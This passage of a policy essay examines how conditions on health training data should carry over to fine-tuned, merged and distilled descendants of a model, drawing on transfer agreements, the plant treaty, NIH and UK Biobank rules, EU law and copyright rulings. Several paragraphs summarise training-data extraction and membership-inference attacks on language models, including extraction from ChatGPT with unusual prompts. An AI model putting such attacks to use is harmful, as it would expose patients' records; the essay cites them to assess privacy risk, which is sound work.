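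UK Biobank can enforce its agreement against the institutions that sign it. It can audit them after a suspected security incident, end the project, bar their researchers from further access indefinitely and inform their funders. It caps damages at the access fees for most breaches, but not when someone shares the data without permission. The data can still be copied, and UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes an offer to sell participants' data in China as a serious breach of the agreement. Only the signatories can enforce the agreement, so the participants whose data it protects cannot sue under it.

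### The plant treaty's chain of contracts

Crop breeders use a system that comes closer to what is needed for governing model lineage. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004, gives them access to seeds of listed crops held in public collections. Each transfer uses the same contract, which the German genebank IPK provides as its *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*. A breeder can accept it by signing or, for some online orders, by ticking a box.

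Breeders who pass the seed on must do so under a new copy of the same contract and notify the treaty's governing body. The same applies to unfinished varieties they have bred from the seed, and the new contract must also state which original material the variety came from. After that, they have no responsibility for what the next recipient does. This is sensible because it makes passing on the terms the easiest way for a breeder to be free of them. If the same rule applied to A, start-up C would have to name A when it released its model, and the hobbyist would have to name both when releasing M.

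Anyone who sells a finished variety that incorporates the original material must pay into a common fund if they stop others from using the variety for research and breeding. The payment is 1.1% of sales less 30%, or 0.77% of sales. Sellers owe nothing on a variety that stays open to other breeders. They owe only one payment on a variety that incorporates material from several contracts, so royalties cannot accumulate as they can with research tools. Pedigree records are enough to show that a variety incorporates the material, so no one has to look for particular genes.

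Breeders can instead choose a flat rate of 0.5% on all their sales of the same crop, whether or not the varieties contain anything from the public collections. Suppose a company sells $50 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a restricted variety bred from genebank material. It would pay $77,000 under the standard option and $250,000 under the flat rate. The flat rate is cheaper only when such varieties make up more than about 65% of the company's sales of that crop, but nobody has to trace a variety's ancestry. Terms quoted in a committee paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also require a breeder on the flat rate who transfers unfinished material to make the next recipient pay 0.5% on products derived from it.

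The contract's most useful feature for governing models is third-party enforcement. Normally only the two sides of a contract can enforce it. A genebank has no contract with the fourth breeder in a chain, and the third breeder may have closed down or may not want a dispute. The treaty's standard contract therefore names a third-party beneficiary, and FAO fills this role on behalf of the governing body. FAO can demand information and samples from either side of any transfer in the chain, and can start a dispute that ends in binding arbitration.

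Mandatory payments to the fund have been disappointing. At the governing body's meeting in Lima in November 2025, Spain said on behalf of the European countries that such payments by users made up only 2% of contributions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). The exemption for open varieties probably explains part of this. Ordinary plant breeders' rights usually let competitors breed from a protected variety, so a company that relies on them instead of patents often owes nothing.

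Governments had been trying to raise more money since 2013 and failed again in Lima. Developing countries wanted every user to pay by subscription, while many richer countries wanted to keep an option to pay for single uses. Delegates took note of a compromise text but did not adopt it, so the 2006 contract and its rates stayed in force.

The two sides also disagreed about digital sequence information, or genetic sequences stored as data. A breeder who downloads a sequence can learn from a plant without receiving its seed, and so without signing the contract that comes with the seed. Distillation poses the same problem for a model licence, because a developer can train a new model on the original's outputs without receiving its weights or accepting the licence that comes with them.

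### The unfinished WHO system

Negotiators at the World Health Organization (WHO) are trying to deal with samples and sequences together. The WHO Pandemic Agreement needs an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them, such as vaccines. In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival proposals that governments discussed in July. African countries want supplying countries to keep control of samples and raw data, while the European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules.

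Both proposals would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays linked to any sequence made from it. Such an identifier creates no legal duty by itself, so both also include binding contracts that set the terms of onward transfer before a laboratory sends a sample on. A comparable identifier for A could accompany both A's weights and the text A generates, though it would work only if people kept it attached.

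Countries disagree mainly over when obligations should begin. More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would commit users to sharing benefits from the moment they gain access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations on early research would slow it, burden small companies and tempt people to avoid the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that developing countries were still pressing for binding contracts with drug companies when talks resumed in September. The annex remained unfinished in mid-November, when WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

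A company is much easier to bind to terms when it needs the sample than once it has a vaccine to sell. But most research never leads to a product, and negotiating the price of a hypothetical vaccine with every university laboratory would waste a lot of time. The plant treaty's approach seems better, because users agree to the rate at the start and owe nothing until they sell something.

### Delay, refusal and broken terms

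Surveys of biologists confirm that getting materials can be slow and uncertain, though contracts are only part of the reason. *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (Campbell et al., 2002) reports a survey of American geneticists about requests for data or materials behind published research. Forty-seven percent of those who had made requests had been refused at least once in three years, and about 10% of all requests failed. The most common reason scientists gave for withholding something was the effort of supplying it.

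Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) surveyed about 400 academic biomedical researchers for *View from the Bench*. Nineteen percent said their most recent request for a material had gone unfulfilled, and companies refused more often than universities, but only about 1% had delayed a project because of someone else's patent. Their 2007 follow-up, *Where Excludability Matters*, linked refusals to scientific competition, the cost of supplying the material and the supplier's history of commercial activity. These are requesters' accounts, and some holders may have had good reasons to refuse.

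Paperwork does add delay. In *Patents versus Patenting* (Lei, Juneja and Wright, 2009), agricultural biologists reported that the MTAs their administrators insisted on got in the way of exchanges between scientists that had previously worked well. *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) recommends a simple agreement for most early research and a detailed one only where the risks or likely commercial value are high. That advice fits models too, because requiring a long contract for every small fine-tune would mainly lead people to ignore contracts.

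All of these studies concern access. There is much less evidence on how often recipients break the terms they signed, partly because providers rarely see what happens in recipients' laboratories.

In the 2005 survey, scientists negotiated over materials because the holder could refuse to send them. They mostly ignored patents, and only about 5% regularly checked for them, because nothing stopped them from using a published method. The university that releases A is like the owner of a cell line before release and can insist on a signature, but once the weights are public it is more like a patent holder, and most users will never look up its rights.

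## Deciding whether a model inherits the conditions on its training data

A transfer contract can list the kinds of descendant it covers, as the UBMTA does, but someone must still decide which kind a trained model is. Every condition on the training records also applies to the model's weights if the weights count as another form of those records, but few apply if the weights count as a research finding, like a published average. Custodians of health data have reached different conclusions on this question, and so have courts.

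### What three custodians allow

NIH releases some human genomic data only to scientists whose projects it has approved. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes any generative model they develop from the data, including its parameters, as a "data derivative". The scientists may train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators NIH has also approved, and they can't keep it after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. The notice does not mention models that only classify or predict, such as one that calculates a risk score from a genome.

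Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the ban as a temporary pause. NIH was worried that generative models could memorise and leak their training data, and it asked for comments on the risk and on technical protections by 16 July. Its index, *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, now includes the replies, but the consultation page, *Comment Form*, last updated in June 2026, gives no outcome.

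NIH's later documents did not settle the matter either. Its draft Controlled-Access Data Policy (December 2025) proposed controls on eleven kinds of human data, from genomes to facial images, but did not mention AI models. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, noticed the omission and, in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, asked for guidance on when researchers may share trained models. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) forbids software developers working with NIH's databases to sell data derivatives and requires them to destroy the derivatives when they finish, but it does not mention models. The temporary pause therefore still seems to be in force, more than twenty months after it began.

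UK Biobank leaves much more to the researcher. Under its guidance, a researcher owns the parameters of a model trained on participants' data but must return them to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other researchers. The researcher may also give the trained model to outsiders if they judge that it could not retrieve any participant's data, generate equivalent data or otherwise substitute for the dataset. Synthetic records count as equivalent data, so a model that generates realistic patient records can fail this test even if none of the patients exist.

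A separate clause forbids researchers from letting participant-level data become part of a publicly available generative model, even by accident. UK Biobank probably had public chatbots in mind, but the wording also fits a model that a researcher trains and publishes.

UK LLC, which links long-running British health studies to official records, has the simplest rule. Researchers can't take any AI model out of its secure computing environment, and they can't bring in a pre-trained model or its weights. They may train a model from scratch inside, though adding AI to an approved project requires a new application and ethical approval. The ban on pre-trained models rules out most work with language models, because few research groups can train one from scratch. UK LLC expects to relax that ban, but hasn't said it expects to let researchers take models out.

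### Whether weights retain records

A model has memorised a passage if someone can get it to reproduce that passage from its weights. Researchers usually test this by supplying the opening of a passage from the training data and checking whether the model continues it word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that larger models memorise more. Models also reproduced more when a passage occurred many times in the training data or when the researchers supplied a longer opening.

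Most of a large model's training text cannot be in its weights, because it would not fit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For model A, that gives:

7 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 25 billion bits ≈ 3 gigabytes

At about four characters per token, A's 7 trillion training tokens come to 28,000 gigabytes, roughly nine thousand times as much. But the biobank records are a tiny part of that text. If each participant's record were 10,000 tokens long, all 30,000 would take up only 1.2 gigabytes. A could therefore hold much of their content, especially if the university repeated the records during training.

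Tests on medical models have found substantial memorisation. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025) examined image generators trained on patients' scans. The generators had memorised about 37% of the patient data, and about 69% of the images they produced were copies of patients' scans. Larger training sets reduced memorisation, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a model like A. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined language models adapted to medicine, some of them using more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. Up to 87% of what a model had memorised in continued training remained after fine-tuning on a new medical task.

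Membership inference aims only to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker might check whether the model predicts the record unusually well compared with a similar model trained without it. Revealing membership alone can be damaging if, for instance, everyone in the dataset has HIV. In a general biobank, membership reveals little more than that someone volunteered, but a successful attack still shows that the weights retain traces of individuals.

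How much a model appears to reveal about its training data depends heavily on the attack. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple methods could not meaningfully recover patients' conditions from a model trained on hospital notes. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested a stronger membership attack on models trained on medical notes. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked the pair correctly 90% of the time, against 66% for earlier attacks.

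Larger models trained on more varied text seem harder to attack. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong attack on models of up to 1 billion parameters, where the corresponding score stayed below 70% in practical settings. This is mildly reassuring about A.

But average scores can hide the people most at risk. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags).

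Suppose an attacker has a list of 1 million people that includes all 30,000 participants whose records went into A. The attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

Participants flagged: 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500

Others flagged: 0.001 × 970,000 = 970

About 61% of the 2,470 people flagged are participants, compared with 3% of the whole list. But the attack misses 95% of participants, and its accuracy averaged over participants and non-participants is only 52%, when random guessing would score 50%. A cruder attack that flagged 40% of participants and 10% of everyone else would average 65%, but only 11% of the people it flagged would be participants. A university that reported only average accuracy would wrongly conclude that the first attack was harmless.

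### What regulators and courts have decided

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information, so regulators need to know whether a model contains personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store none. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, instead required a case-by-case assessment in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December.

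Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the data from the weights or obtain it through queries. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This makes the standard harder to meet for a model with public weights, because anyone can attack it for as long as they like. A developer can offer membership inference tests as part of its evidence.

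The opinion also covers companies that deploy a model someone else trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the deployer must appropriately check how the developer trained it, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. The developer remains responsible for the unlawful training, and regulators can sometimes order it to delete the model.

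Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains copies of its training material. Their reasoning is useful for interpreting contracts that cover anything which "contains" the original, although copyright does not protect the medical facts in a health record. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the picture agency Getty sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion in the English High Court. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy, because making it in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright.

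The judge rejected this argument because Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures. Like NIH's rule, Getty's argument depends on how someone made the model and does not require proof that the weights hold a copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was due to take the claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

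A week after the High Court's judgment, a Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025) the other way. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the parameters themselves were therefore a copy, even though nobody could identify which parameters stored a given line.

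The same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno in July 2026. According to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), the judgment forbids Suno from copying or training on certain songs without permission. The judgment was not yet final, and the appeal in the OpenAI case was still under way. A central issue was whether Suno's system stores songs (Rhein-Zeitung, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*, 2026).

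The English judgment and the first Munich one conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts asked what was in the weights, but the Munich court had evidence that the model output lyrics. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, some rights holders will be able to sue over a model's output without proving what its weights contain.

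### The answers for A, C, M and S

Suppose that each of these rules in turn applied to the biobank records used to train A.

| Rule | A | C | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | A derivative, so the university could not publish it | Probably a derivative, because its weights are A's with small changes | Uncertain, because A's line supplied only part of it | Doubtful, because it has none of A's weights |
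| UK Biobank | Publishable only if it could not reproduce or imitate the records, and perhaps not at all | No separate test | No separate test | No separate test |
| UK LLC | Could never leave the secure environment | Could not be made outside it | Could not be made outside it | Could not be made outside it |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Contains personal data unless extraction is very unlikely | Needs its own assessment | Needs its own assessment | Needs its own assessment |
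| *Getty* and *GEMA* | A copy of any passage it has memorised | A copy of any passage that survived fine-tuning | A copy of any passage that survived the merge | A copy only of passages that reached it through M's text |

Under NIH's or UK LLC's rule, A should have no descendants. If the university published A anyway, it would break its agreement, but start-up C and the hobbyist signed no agreement. NIH does not say whether something made from a data derivative is itself a derivative, so the answers for C, M and S are inferences from the rule's purpose.

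UK Biobank's test has a different weakness, because the researcher applies it to A and nobody has to repeat it for C. Fine-tuning on only 1 billion tokens would probably leave much of what A had memorised in place, and it can also make memorised text easier to extract. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which NIH cites, reports extracting more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 of unusual prompts. A later version of the work used fine-tuning to recover training text that ChatGPT did not normally reveal.

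Start-up C can't easily test for this itself, because a proper test compares the model's output with the original records, which C is not allowed to see. The university or the biobank would have to run the test, and neither has a duty to once A is public.

Merging C with an unrelated model probably damages many memorised passages, since each weight moves well away from its old value. S is even further removed, but distillation does not guarantee privacy. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports successful membership attacks on models that had learned only from another model's answers and were not trained on the private records. Such an attack on S seems unlikely to succeed, because traces of the records would have to survive fine-tuning, a merge and then distillation. A company selling S in the EU would still need evidence that the risk is low.

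### Should every model count as a derivative?

Counting every model as a derivative is the cautious rule. The university cannot recall A once it is public, and the tests on hospital notes show how quickly a better attack can overturn a reassuring result. The rule is also easy to apply, because nobody has to measure anything, and it respects the limits that participants agreed to, even when no one can identify the participants.

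But the rule can restrict models that reveal almost nothing. NIH has overreached in a similar way before. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's genetic profile could use a group's summary statistics to tell whether that person was in the group. NIH took such statistics off open access and did not restore them for most studies until 2018. The American Society of Human Genetics, in its comments to NIH, argues that experience from large projects shows that the actual risk from sharing aggregated data is very low.

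Deleting models when a project closes also makes published results harder to check. The rule has no obvious stopping point. If S inherits A's conditions because it learned from M's text, so does any later model that happens to learn from S's text on the web.

A leakage test avoids these problems by restricting only the models that could expose someone. A university could publish a harmless risk calculator but withhold a model that reproduces patients' notes. The test's main weakness is that it checks only confidentiality, while the original conditions protect other things too. A model with no memorised records could still help an insurer set prices, and UK Biobank stopped approving access for insurers. Selling S is also not health-related research, even if S passes a leakage test.

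The test is weak, too, when the person applying it wants to publish the model, as under UK Biobank's rule. Differential privacy offers stronger evidence. This training method adds carefully measured noise to limit how much any one piece of data can affect the model, and it puts a ceiling on every possible membership attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, has an ε of 2. If the same guarantee covered each participant in A, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could flag at most about 0.74% of participants. In the earlier example, the attack would flag nearly 1,200 names, 222 of them participants, instead of 2,470 names with 1,500 participants. But VaultGemma's guarantee covers stretches of 1,024 tokens, so someone with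 a longer record gets less protection. The model also performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

It is better to treat confidentiality and purpose separately. A duty of confidentiality should apply to every model that can reveal a record, however many steps it is from A, and to no others. Limits on purpose should apply to A whether or not it leaks, because the university chose to train it on records given for health research. The licence determines how far those limits apply to models derived from A, since neither the opinion nor the copyright cases would extend them to a model that contains no personal data or copies.

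The university's simplest solution is to leave the records out of the public model. Assuming 10,000 tokens per record, they make up about 0.004% of A's training text, so a version without them would be almost as good for general purposes. The university could then train a second version on the records and keep it in a secure environment, provided the custodian allows pre-trained weights into that environment, which UK LLC does not.

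Outside researchers could send questions to that second version without receiving its weights. NIH already allows something similar for imputation, which fills gaps in one person's genetic data by comparing it with other people's. Scientists upload their data to a secure server, which returns encrypted results and deletes the data after seven days. NIH's December draft would allow more of these servers if a federal agency funds or runs them. A server's answers can also leak information, but the custodian can limit the questions and shut the server down if something goes wrong.

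## Approving a change from research to commercial use

Permission to train a model for research does not include permission to sell it. When someone wants to build a product from a research model, the university and the custodian have to recheck the training data and the terms on which they obtained it. European law gives researchers several freedoms that other users lack, but each depends on the purpose of the work and can end when that purpose changes.

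### Purpose limitation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal data and forbids later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. Unless it has fresh consent or a specific law to rely on, an organisation must decide whether a new use is compatible by considering how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, in what circumstances it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards would protect them. A hospital could probably use appointment records to plan its staffing, but it could not sell them to a mortgage lender.

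The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which data was originally collected, as long as researchers take precautions such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes where possible. Researchers still need a legal basis for using the data, and a further justification if it concerns health.

Companies can benefit from this presumption too. Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) note in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* that the GDPR's preamble counts privately funded work and technological development as research. European regulators add that a research project must meet the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A drug company that tests a hypothesis on hospital records can therefore be doing research, but selling a chatbot is not research even when a university does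 it.

Start-up C needs its own justification for putting a version of A into a product, unless A contains no personal data.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will give researchers, companies and public bodies a common way to apply for health records across the EU. The regulation that created it entered into force on 26 March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other categories follow in March 2031. The European Commission has until March 2027 to settle many of the technical details.

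Applicants will apply to a health data access body, a national office that can require hospitals and other holders to supply records. If the office approves, it issues a data permit for a stated purpose. It normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more if necessary. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once.

The regulation allows data to be used for only six purposes. Only public bodies and those acting for them may use it for public health work, policymaking and official statistics. Anyone can apply to use data for education in health care, scientific research or improving care.

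An applicant who wants to train an AI model will usually have to show that the work is scientific research. The work must also contribute to public health or the assessment of health technology, or help keep care, medicines and medical devices safe and effective. Under the legally non-binding guideline by Andacheh and colleagues, a commercial interest does not disqualify a project. Officials can ask for a study protocol, the source of funding, ethics approval and a data-handling plan. In the guideline, a project that mainly trains an existing AI system and produces little new knowledge is a borderline case. Firm B's continued training of A could easily be such a case.

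The regulation forbids some uses of the data, however the applicant describes them. These include making decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums or refusing them a job. The regulation also bans using the data for marketing, for developing harmful products, or in any way that conflicts with national ethics rules.

A change of purpose requires a new application. Andacheh and colleagues give the example of a company that gets data under the research heading to develop a tool for predicting how an illness will progress. Once the tool is in use, the company can apply again, under the heading of improving care, for newer records to update it.

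Approved users analyse records in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which they can download only non-personal data. The download rule does not mention trained models, but it should block any model that could reveal someone's record. It is less clear whether the bans on certain uses still apply to a model after it has been lawfully downloaded, for instance if an insurer buys it.

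The British campaign group medConfidential takes a stricter view in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). It argues that researchers should test a model inside the environment and take out only what they have learned, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This suits a model built to answer a research question but would rule out most commercial products, because customers need to run the model.

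Patients can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. A Portuguese health service flyer by SPMS (2025) misleadingly states that others may use citizens' data "with their consent", when the regulation allows use unless they object. An opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so someone who objects after a company has its permit stays in that company's training data. Countries may also override an opt-out for certain public bodies.

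### When the AI Act's research exemptions end

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development of any model before it goes on the market or into use, except tests in real-world conditions. Both have applied since February 2025.

The first exemption ends when research is no longer the only purpose. The second ends when a developer first supplies the model commercially, even free of charge, or starts using it in its own business. The developer must then meet the Act's duties for that kind of model or product.

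The university's use of A in its own laboratory is exempt. The public release of A is harder to classify. A research-only licence is good evidence of the university's purpose, but a regulator could also look at how the university promotes A and whether it earns anything from the release. The company selling S is much easier to classify, because it is supplying a commercial product and the university's exemption does not cover it.

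### Copyright, LAION and Stable Diffusion

Training a model usually involves copying text or pictures that belong to other people. A 2019 EU directive permits this for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, under two exceptions. The scientific exception lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy anything they can lawfully access, and copyright owners cannot opt out. The general exception lets anyone copy for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has opted out. For material on the web, owners must opt out in a machine-readable form.

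A research organisation can lose the first exception if a company controls the organisation and gets preferential access to its results. Without this rule, a company could set up a non-profit to collect material that the company itself was not allowed to copy.

LAION, a German non-profit, was accused of something similar. It published a dataset of over 5.85 billion image-text pairs, each linking to a picture on the web, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Stability AI, which had helped sponsor the dataset, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model's developers had trained it on part of the dataset, and Stability sold access to the model.

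The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website while assembling the dataset. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the scientific exception covered the download. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's links with Stability, but the court found no proof that Stability controlled LAION or had preferential access to its results. As D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* explains, the court did not think it mattered that others could later use the dataset to train commercial models.

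A higher court in Hamburg agreed in December 2025. It also held that LAION could rely on the general exception, because the agency's website banned automated downloading only in ordinary English, which software could not reliably interpret in 2021. That reasoning may not help someone who copies pictures today, since current language models can interpret such a ban. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists a further appeal as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

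These rulings protect LAION but not the companies that use its dataset. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, notes that the first decision concerned only the preparation of training data. Anyone training a model from LAION's links has to download the pictures again, and a company doing this in the EU would normally need the general exception. LAION therefore kept its research privilege even though its work was used commercially, but Stability did not gain that privilege. This division makes legal sense, but it is little comfort to photographers, because the non-profit had already done the expensive work of finding and sorting their pictures.

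To train model A, the university could copy text for research even where the owners had opted out. Firm B would have to exclude opted-out text from its own 2.8 trillion tokens. If A's weights contain copies of memorised passages, as the Munich court found for OpenAI's models, B would also need a right to copy those passages when it copies the weights.

### Foresight

During the pandemic, England's health service began collecting data from family doctors' records for COVID-19 purposes only. Researchers at University College London and King's College London later used the data, along with hospital and other records, to train Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a language model predicts the next word. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the project used Meta's Llama 2.

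The records covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. Names and other direct identifiers had been removed. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model, which both stayed in a secure environment. Foresight was therefore never a commercial product, and the dispute was about whether it had gone beyond pandemic research.

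The project's official title referred to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", but its stated aims were much wider. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's public register entry, records approval in December 2023 and describes a single model for all diseases that might help with screening and simulated drug trials. The researchers could reasonably argue that predicting who would suffer most in a pandemic requires a model of people's other illnesses. However, NHS England's page listed uses beyond COVID-19 research among the team's next aims, and Ellershaw (2025), one of the researchers, acknowledged on a slide that the data was available only for COVID-19 research.

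A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that records supplied by doctors were being used to train AI. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England replied that approved researchers had worked under a proper agreement, which a group representing family doctors had reviewed. It still paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer investigated.

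In *Medical Records*, Merron (2025), a minister, told the House of Lords that independent advisers had reviewed the overall data-sharing agreement several times between 2020 and 2022 but had not reviewed individual projects. The research consortium's oversight committee, which included a health service representative, approved those. The project could therefore advance without anyone outside the consortium and the health service having to decide whether a general model of disease still counted as COVID-19 research.

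In July 2025 medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner. The only detailed account of the outcome comes from medConfidential itself, which is fiercely critical of the project. According to its report *The Adolescent Health Study*, the Commissioner found that NHS England was responsible for the data and accepted its view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. In a paper published in August 2026, the researchers said they had trained several versions of the model but had not yet asked to take any results out when the pause began. The project was still on hold.

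Meanwhile, the government opened the pandemic data to other research by a more careful route. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) describes a legal direction, issued in February 2026, that lets NHS England share family doctors' records with approved studies, mainly for participants who have explicitly consented. NHS England audited how UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England obtain consent, and outside groups, including doctors' representatives, checked the results. Each study must also meet published criteria and sign a contract. Foresight could not use this route for its 57 million patients because they were never asked for consent.

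Doctors accepted some wider uses of patient records. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reported that the BMA supported extending OpenSAFELY, an Oxford system for analysing family doctors' records, beyond COVID-19. Health officials could probably have avoided much of the trouble over Foresight by consulting the doctors before training began.

### A review procedure, applied to A

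The person who wants the new use should apply before the first commercial trigger, such as a sale or a paid trial. For example, start-up C might want to sell a tool, built on its version of A, that drafts letters for patients leaving hospital. Three sets of permissions need checking, and approval of one does not imply approval of the others.

| What needs checking | Who asks whom | Evidence | Reasons to refuse |
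|---|---|---|---|
| The biobank records | The university asks the biobank's access committee | The consent form and leaflets, the original project approval, and tests of whether the model reveals records | The product falls outside what participants accepted, or the model can expose someone |
| The copied text | C asks the university for its sources, then any owners whose permission it needs | A list of sources, the exception the university relied on, and tests for memorised passages | The model contains copies that C has no right to use |
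| The university's licence | C asks the university | The product's purpose and customers, every model and dataset C used, and C's safety tests | The purpose is unacceptable, or C cannot account for what it used |

C first asks the university for a commercial licence. The university cannot grant one on its own, because it received the records under the biobank's terms. The university also has a financial interest if it charges for licences, so the biobank's committee should include people who would not benefit from approval. The committee should publish its reasons and work to a deadline, perhaps the three months allowed under the EHDS.

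C has a fair case under consent terms like UK Biobank's, because participants accepted that research might lead to commercial treatments, and a hospital tool at least serves patients. The committee would still have to decide whether C's product resulted from health research or whether A was a general-purpose model from the start. It could approve this one product on condition that C's version passes a leakage test and that C applies again before selling it for another purpose.

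The committee should refuse to approve a tool for setting insurance premiums. It should also refuse to let the company sell S as a general chatbot, because participants agreed to health research.

The university could offer the company a version of A trained without the records, but making one after the event would be expensive. Assume that one chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

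3×10^23 operations ÷ 4×10^14 per second ≈ 208,000 hours

208,000 hours × $2 ≈ $400,000

If the university had saved a copy of A before adding the records, it could resume training from that copy and might save most of this money. It should therefore add sensitive data last, if the research allows, and save a copy of the model just before doing so.

The hobbyist who made M may never apply, and the company selling S will apply only if it knows that A is among its model's ancestors. Before releasing A, the university should therefore ask the biobank about commercial use, even if the university has no commercial plans of its own.

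### Too slow or too late?

Researchers have good reason to complain about slow approval, which can delay useful treatments. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to the use of their health records when they joined, but the direction giving the study a clear route to family doctors' data came only in 2026. A researcher quoted in Usher Institute's *Secure access to consented GP data marks major step forward* welcomed it as having arrived "at long last". Even then, the three studies covered by the direction had to meet more conditions before NHS England would send them any data.

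Reviewing a model can also cost far more than the work being reviewed. C's fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens takes about 4×10^19 operations, or 29 hours on the same chip, and costs less than $60. A three-month review of every such model would be out of all proportion to that work. Large companies could wait that long, but small ones would give up or not apply.

The opposite complaint is that review comes after the important decisions. The Foresight team had already trained its model when the doctors objected. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when a court ruled on one photograph in LAION's dataset. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) draws on four American projects that were building health datasets for AI. It recommends governance at every step, from choosing the data to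 deciding who may download it.

For a model with public weights, a late review is a more serious problem than a slow one, because even a faster committee could not recall A after its release. The full review should take place before the university trains on the records and again before it publishes the weights, when refusal still has some effect.

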